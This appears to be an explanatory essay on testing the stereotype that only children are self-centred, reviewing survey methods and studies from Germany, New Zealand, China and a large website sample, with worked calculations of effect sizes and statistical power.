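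Panels recruited at random are less vulnerable to cheating, mostly because it pays so little. Members of Pew's panel take fewer than two surveys a month, at about $11 each, and cannot open a second account. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, even under several names.

Some companies now have AI models answer surveys instead of people. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that these artificial respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. Listeners make the same errors with generics, so asking a chatbot to imitate a hundred only children would be a poor way to check a stereotype about them.

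### What one person can do

Few people can commission a survey, but anyone can improve on three cases that happened to come to mind.

Striking people come to mind first, so a speaker testing a claim about only children does better to start from a list made for another purpose, such as the contacts in a phone or an old class photograph. The speaker can go through it in order, marking who has siblings before thinking about anyone's character. If the speaker doesn't know whether someone has siblings, the right entry is "don't know", even if that person behaves like an only child.

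A test of whether only children are selfish should also include people with siblings. The same question should be asked about each person, and it should be about something they did. "Has this person gone out of their way for someone in the past year?" leaves less room for the stereotype than "Is this person selfish?" A friend who knows the same people but not whether they have siblings could answer it independently.

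The speaker can write down what result would refute the claim before checking the list. Suppose the list has 15 only children and the claim is that most only children are self-centred. The speaker could decide to drop "most" if three or fewer of the 15 turn out to be self-centred. If half of all only children were self-centred and these 15 were a random sample, that would happen less than 2 per cent of the time. But this rule is lenient to the claim. Even if the true share were 30 per cent, three or fewer would turn up only about 30 per cent of the time, so four or five self-centred cases should not count as support for the claim.

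**An existing survey may be able to test the claim.** Large national surveys often ask about brothers and sisters as well as about helping, sharing or getting on with others. People don't take part because of an interest in only children, which avoids the problem with Websites B and C. A reader should check how the researchers found their respondents, how many were only children, and whether both groups answered the same questions. If an article reports only that one group scored "significantly higher", the original study usually gives the two percentages or averages.

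## A worked case: are only children more self-centred?

Researchers have compared only children with other people since the 1920s, so there is data to test the stereotype that they are more self-centred. Most results contradict it, but a very large recent study found a small difference consistent with it.

### How common the belief is

In the 1890s E. W. Bohannon of Clark University in Massachusetts asked 200 people about only children they knew. According to *Parental Response to Only Children*, nearly all described these children as excessively spoiled. The survey covered many social circles, but respondents could choose which only children to describe. To show that only children were different, Bohannon would also have needed the same people's descriptions of children with siblings.

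In a 2020 paper, "The End of a Stereotype", the psychologists Michael Dufner, Mitja Back, Franz Oehme and Stefan Schmukle measured the stereotype before testing whether it was true. They gave 556 people statements such as "I secretly take pleasure in the failure of my rivals" and asked how well each one fitted a typical only child and, separately, a typical person with siblings (Reynolds, 2019, *The stereotype of the narcissistic only child is widespread*). The statements covered two sides of narcissism, admiration (seeking attention and flattery) and rivalry (running other people down). Participants rated the typical only child higher on both.

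Only children took the same view. *Only Children in the 21st Century* (Stronge, Shaver and colleagues, 2019) cites a review in which they judged only children as a group harshly but themselves fairly kindly, apparently treating the case they knew best, their own, as an exception.

In China, where the government limited most urban couples to one child from around 1979, the stereotype led some employers to discourage only children from applying for jobs, the Los Angeles Times reported in *China’s ‘Little Emperor’ generation fits stereotypes, study finds* (2013). The newspaper also reported that studies had largely failed to find the selfishness and laziness that grandparents and teachers were sure of.

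### What the older studies found

In 1986 Toni Falbo and Denise Polit pooled more than a hundred studies of only children. On measures of character and adjustment, people without siblings did better than people from families with three or more children. The following year they published an analysis of personality studies from 1926 to 1985. They found no reliable difference in generosity, cooperativeness or self-control, but self-esteem was higher among only children, who also had better relationships with their parents.

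*The Well-Being of Only Children*, an article from the 1980s, reports that reviewers of the research on only children unanimously rejected the idea that they are at a disadvantage. Stronge and colleagues point out that many of the studies were small and measured personality inconsistently. Such studies could easily have missed a small difference, but they are unlikely to have missed one as large as the stereotype implies.

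### Germany and New Zealand

Dufner's team then looked for the difference in a nationally representative panel of German households. Dolan (2019), in *Study finds no evidence that only children are more narcissistic*, reports a sample of 233 only children and 1,577 people with siblings. The only children did not score higher on admiration or rivalry, whether or not the researchers adjusted for background. The panel's own description of the questionnaire, SOEP's *Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire Short Scale (NARQ-S)*, lists selfishness and entitlement as parts of the hostile side of narcissism, so the test comes close to what people mean by self-centred. Foster, Raley and Isen (2020) reached the same conclusion in *Further evidence that only children are not more narcissistic*.

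Stronge and colleagues used a much larger survey, which sampled people at random from New Zealand's electoral roll. Their data covered 20,592 adults, about one in twenty of whom had no siblings. Participants rated themselves from 1 to 7 on four statements for each of six traits. One trait was honesty-humility, a mixture of sincerity, modesty and lack of greed. Its statements were about entitlement and luxury, such as "[I] deserve more things in life", and the researchers reversed the scores so that 7 was the most modest.

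Only children averaged 5.26 on honesty-humility, and people with siblings averaged 5.36. Researchers usually divide such a gap by the standard deviation so that they can compare results from different scales, which here gives 0.085. Stronge and colleagues calculate that a random only child will score lower on honesty-humility than a random person with siblings about 52 per cent of the time. By comparison, a random man is taller than a random woman 92 per cent of the time.

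The gap was about the same at every age and for both sexes. Only children did not differ significantly from others in agreeableness, which in this questionnaire is mostly sympathy for others. They also reported slightly more neuroticism and openness and slightly less conscientiousness, a combination that is not much like the stereotype.

### Seven hundred thousand test-takers

The psychologists Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee added a question about birth order to their website, where anyone can take the personality test they devised. In *Personality differences between birth order categories and across sibship sizes* (2025), they report that middle children had the highest average honesty-humility and agreeableness, followed by youngest, oldest and only children. The gap between middle and only children was at least 0.20 standard deviations. The sample was 710,797 people, according to Live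 Science's *Middle children are more agreeable, humble and honest than siblings*.

A middle child has at least two siblings, so the result might reflect family size rather than birth order. Ashton and Lee therefore asked another 74,920 people how many children had grown up in their household. Scores on honesty-humility and agreeableness both rose with the number of children. Only children scored 0.30 standard deviations lower on honesty-humility than people from families with six or more children, and 0.36 lower on agreeableness. Among people from families of the same size, the oldest scored at most 0.10 lower than the others.

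Two large 2015 studies, by contrast, had found almost no link between birth order and personality. The Association for Psychological Science's *Birth Order Has Little Effect on Narrow Personality Traits* reports that a team including the psychologist Julia Rohrer ran more than 7,000 analyses and found no link with traits such as trust or patience. But those studies concerned birth order, and Ashton and Lee also found that it mattered little once they allowed for family size.

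### Why the results differ

The studies measured different traits, and none used a scale called "self-centredness". A person can be greedy without being grandiose. "Agreeableness" also means different things in different studies. In Ashton and Lee's test it means being forgiving, patient and willing to compromise, so only children could be as sympathetic as other people in the New Zealand study and still score lower on agreeableness in the website study.

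The figure of 0.20 compares only children with middle children, who had the highest scores. The everyday claim compares only children with everyone who has siblings. That gap must be smaller, because the oldest and youngest children scored closer to only children.

The German study was also too small to find a gap like New Zealand's. In standard deviations, the standard error of a difference between two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people is

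√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) = √(1/233 + 1/1,577) = 0.070

A gap normally has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.14 here, to count as significant. A study of this size would detect a true gap of 0.2 about 81 per cent of the time, and a true gap of 0.085 about 23 per cent of the time. Dufner's remark that only children are "not substantially more narcissistic" is therefore a fair summary, but "The End of a Stereotype" claims more than a sample with 233 only children can support, because the study could have missed a true gap of 0.1.

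Ashton and Lee's sample is opt-in, so its averages may be far from those of the general population. The comparison between groups is probably still sound, as it was for the invented Website A, because people came to take a general personality test and birth order was only a background question. Other differences between large and small families are a more serious problem.

Religious parents tend to have more children and to bring them up religiously, and religious people score higher on both traits. When Ashton and Lee allowed for religion, the gaps shrank by about a quarter, which would take 0.36 down to 0.27. Ruben Arslan, a researcher at the University of Leipzig, objected in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study finds that being born into a large family is associated with* (2024) that Ashton and Lee had not allowed for country, social class or the personality of parents who choose large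 families. If people in some region are more cooperative and also have more children, the pooled data will show a link with family size even if siblings have no effect, as happened when the city and the countryside were pooled in the invented region.

Arslan's objection would also explain why the gap was smaller in New Zealand, a single country. A short questionnaire measures a trait less precisely, which shrinks gaps, but this explains little of the difference. The four statements had a reliability of 0.77, and correcting for that raises the gap only from 0.085 to about 0.10.

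The steady rise with each extra sibling could mean that siblings make people more cooperative, and Ashton and Lee suggest that children in large families have to cooperate more often. But religion and region would also produce a steady rise if larger families are more likely to be religious or to live in regions where people are more cooperative.

### Sharing money and stickers

All these adults described themselves, and selfish people may not admit that they are selfish. That would hide a difference only if people without siblings flattered themselves more than others did, which is possible because they know the stereotype. Tests of behaviour avoid this problem.

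*Only children are no more selfish than those with siblings* (Young, 2021) describes a study in which a Chinese team led by Xuegang Zheng offered 99 students small sums of money, which they could keep or share with people ranging from their parents to strangers. Only children shared as much as the others. In a separate study, 391 adults rated their own altruism, and again only children did not differ from people with siblings. Both samples were small, so the studies could easily have missed a modest difference. If the true gap were 0.2 standard deviations, the larger study would have had about an even chance of detecting it, and the smaller one about one chance in six.

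Results for children are mixed. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal development of children's sharing behaviour*, followed several hundred children in rural China from the age of three or four and found that only children shared fewer stickers than children with siblings. Other Chinese researchers have found no difference in generosity, or have found that only children are more generous. In a 2004 American study of more than 20,000 kindergarten pupils, discussed in Scientific American's *Only children not so lonely*, teachers rated only children's social skills as weaker. The teachers may have known which pupils had siblings, which could have influenced their ratings.

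Families with one young child also differ from other families in ways that could affect behaviour. *Family structure and birth order*, a study of 19,987 preschoolers in western China, found differences in income, education and parents' age. The parents of only children were 33 on average, and those of second-born children were 36. Some of these only children will presumably have a sibling before long.

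China's one-child policy offers a way round the problem because parents did not choose it. Scientific American reports that Xin Meng and colleagues tested 421 people from around Beijing, born between 1975 and 1983. Almost all of those born after 1979 were only children, compared with about a fifth of those born earlier. The magazine describes the later group as more pessimistic, neurotic and selfish.

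This is the best evidence for a causal effect, but it depends on nothing else having differed between the two groups. The later group was younger when tested and grew up in a faster-changing economy. Growing up where hardly anyone has siblings may also differ from being an only child in a class where most children have them.

### What acquaintances could reveal

Suppose that only children are, on average, more self-centred by 0.2 standard deviations, which is a generous assumption given the New Zealand result. Suppose also that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the speaker meets people at random and judges them perfectly.

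1. Take one only child and one person with siblings. The difference between their scores averages 0.2. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The difference is above zero with the probability that a bell curve gives for 0.2/1.41 = 0.14, which is 56 per cent. A coin would do nearly as well.
2. Now take three only children and ten others, and compare the averages. The variance of an average is 1 divided by the number of people, so the variance of the difference is 1/3 + 1/10 = 0.433 and its standard deviation is 0.66. Since 0.2/0.66 = 0.30, the comparison points the right way 62 per cent of the time.
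3. To detect the gap reliably, the speaker needs a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80 per cent of the time, the true gap has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above that line, making 2.80 in all. With *n* people in each group the standard error is √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × (2.80/0.2)² = 392.

The same steps give the figures for the other gaps.

| Gap in standard deviations | Where it comes from | Random only child is the more self-centred | Three against ten point the right way | People needed per group |
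|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.085 | Honesty-humility in New Zealand | 52% | 55% | about 2,170 |
| 0.20 | Only against middle children, website | 56% | 62% | about 390 |
| 0.36 | Agreeableness, only children against families of six or more, website | 60% | 71% | about 120 |

In Dolan (2025), *Are middle children more cooperative and honest?*, Ashton and Lee use the 60 per cent figure themselves when they explain that nobody can tell much about a person from the size of their family.

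With three only children and ten others, a significance test would detect a true gap of 0.2 standard deviations about 6 per cent of the time, and would find a gap 5 per cent of the time even if there were none. Few people know 390 only children, and anyone who did would know them through the same school, town or job.

### Which readings survive

The claim that every only child is self-centred is inconsistent with the data. Even if only children are on average 0.2 standard deviations more self-centred than children with siblings, a randomly chosen only child will be less self-centred than a randomly chosen child with siblings 44 per cent of the time.

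Whether most only children are self-centred depends on the cutoff, and the questionnaires don't set one. In New Zealand, if scores roughly followed a bell curve, about 15 per cent of only children and 13 per cent of other people scored on the entitled side of the scale's midpoint. Someone could choose a lower cutoff, since people tend to describe themselves kindly. But with a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, any cutoff that counts half of only children as self-centred also counts 42 per cent of people with siblings, so most only children can be self-centred only if the trait is nearly as common among everyone else.

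Only children may be self-centred slightly more often than people with siblings. They scored lower on honesty-humility in both the New Zealand and website samples. The German study found no gap in narcissism, but it could not have ruled out a small one. The studies rule out a large difference among adults in these countries.

It is still unclear whether being an only child makes people more self-centred, because nearly all the evidence compares families that also differ in other ways, and the Chinese natural experiment compares different generations. This evidence can't refute the general claim that "only children are self-centred" until the speaker specifies what would make it true, but a listener who took it to mean that nearly all only children are self-centred would be badly wrong.

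The believer with three self-centred friends who were only children had a little evidence. If 30 per cent of people with siblings count as self-centred, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would mean that 37 per cent of only children do. The chance that three random only children are all self-centred would then be 5.2 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent if there were no gap, so the gap makes this result about 1.9 times as likely. If the believer notices self-centred people ten times as readily as others, whatever their family, that ratio falls to 1.2.

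Even on the better of these figures, a speaker who had thought the gap as likely as not should now be 66 per cent sure it exists. The chance that the next only child they meet is self-centred rises from 34 to 35 per cent. Someone who had no idea how common self-centredness is could reasonably have changed their estimate much more, but most adults have met enough people with siblings to have some idea.
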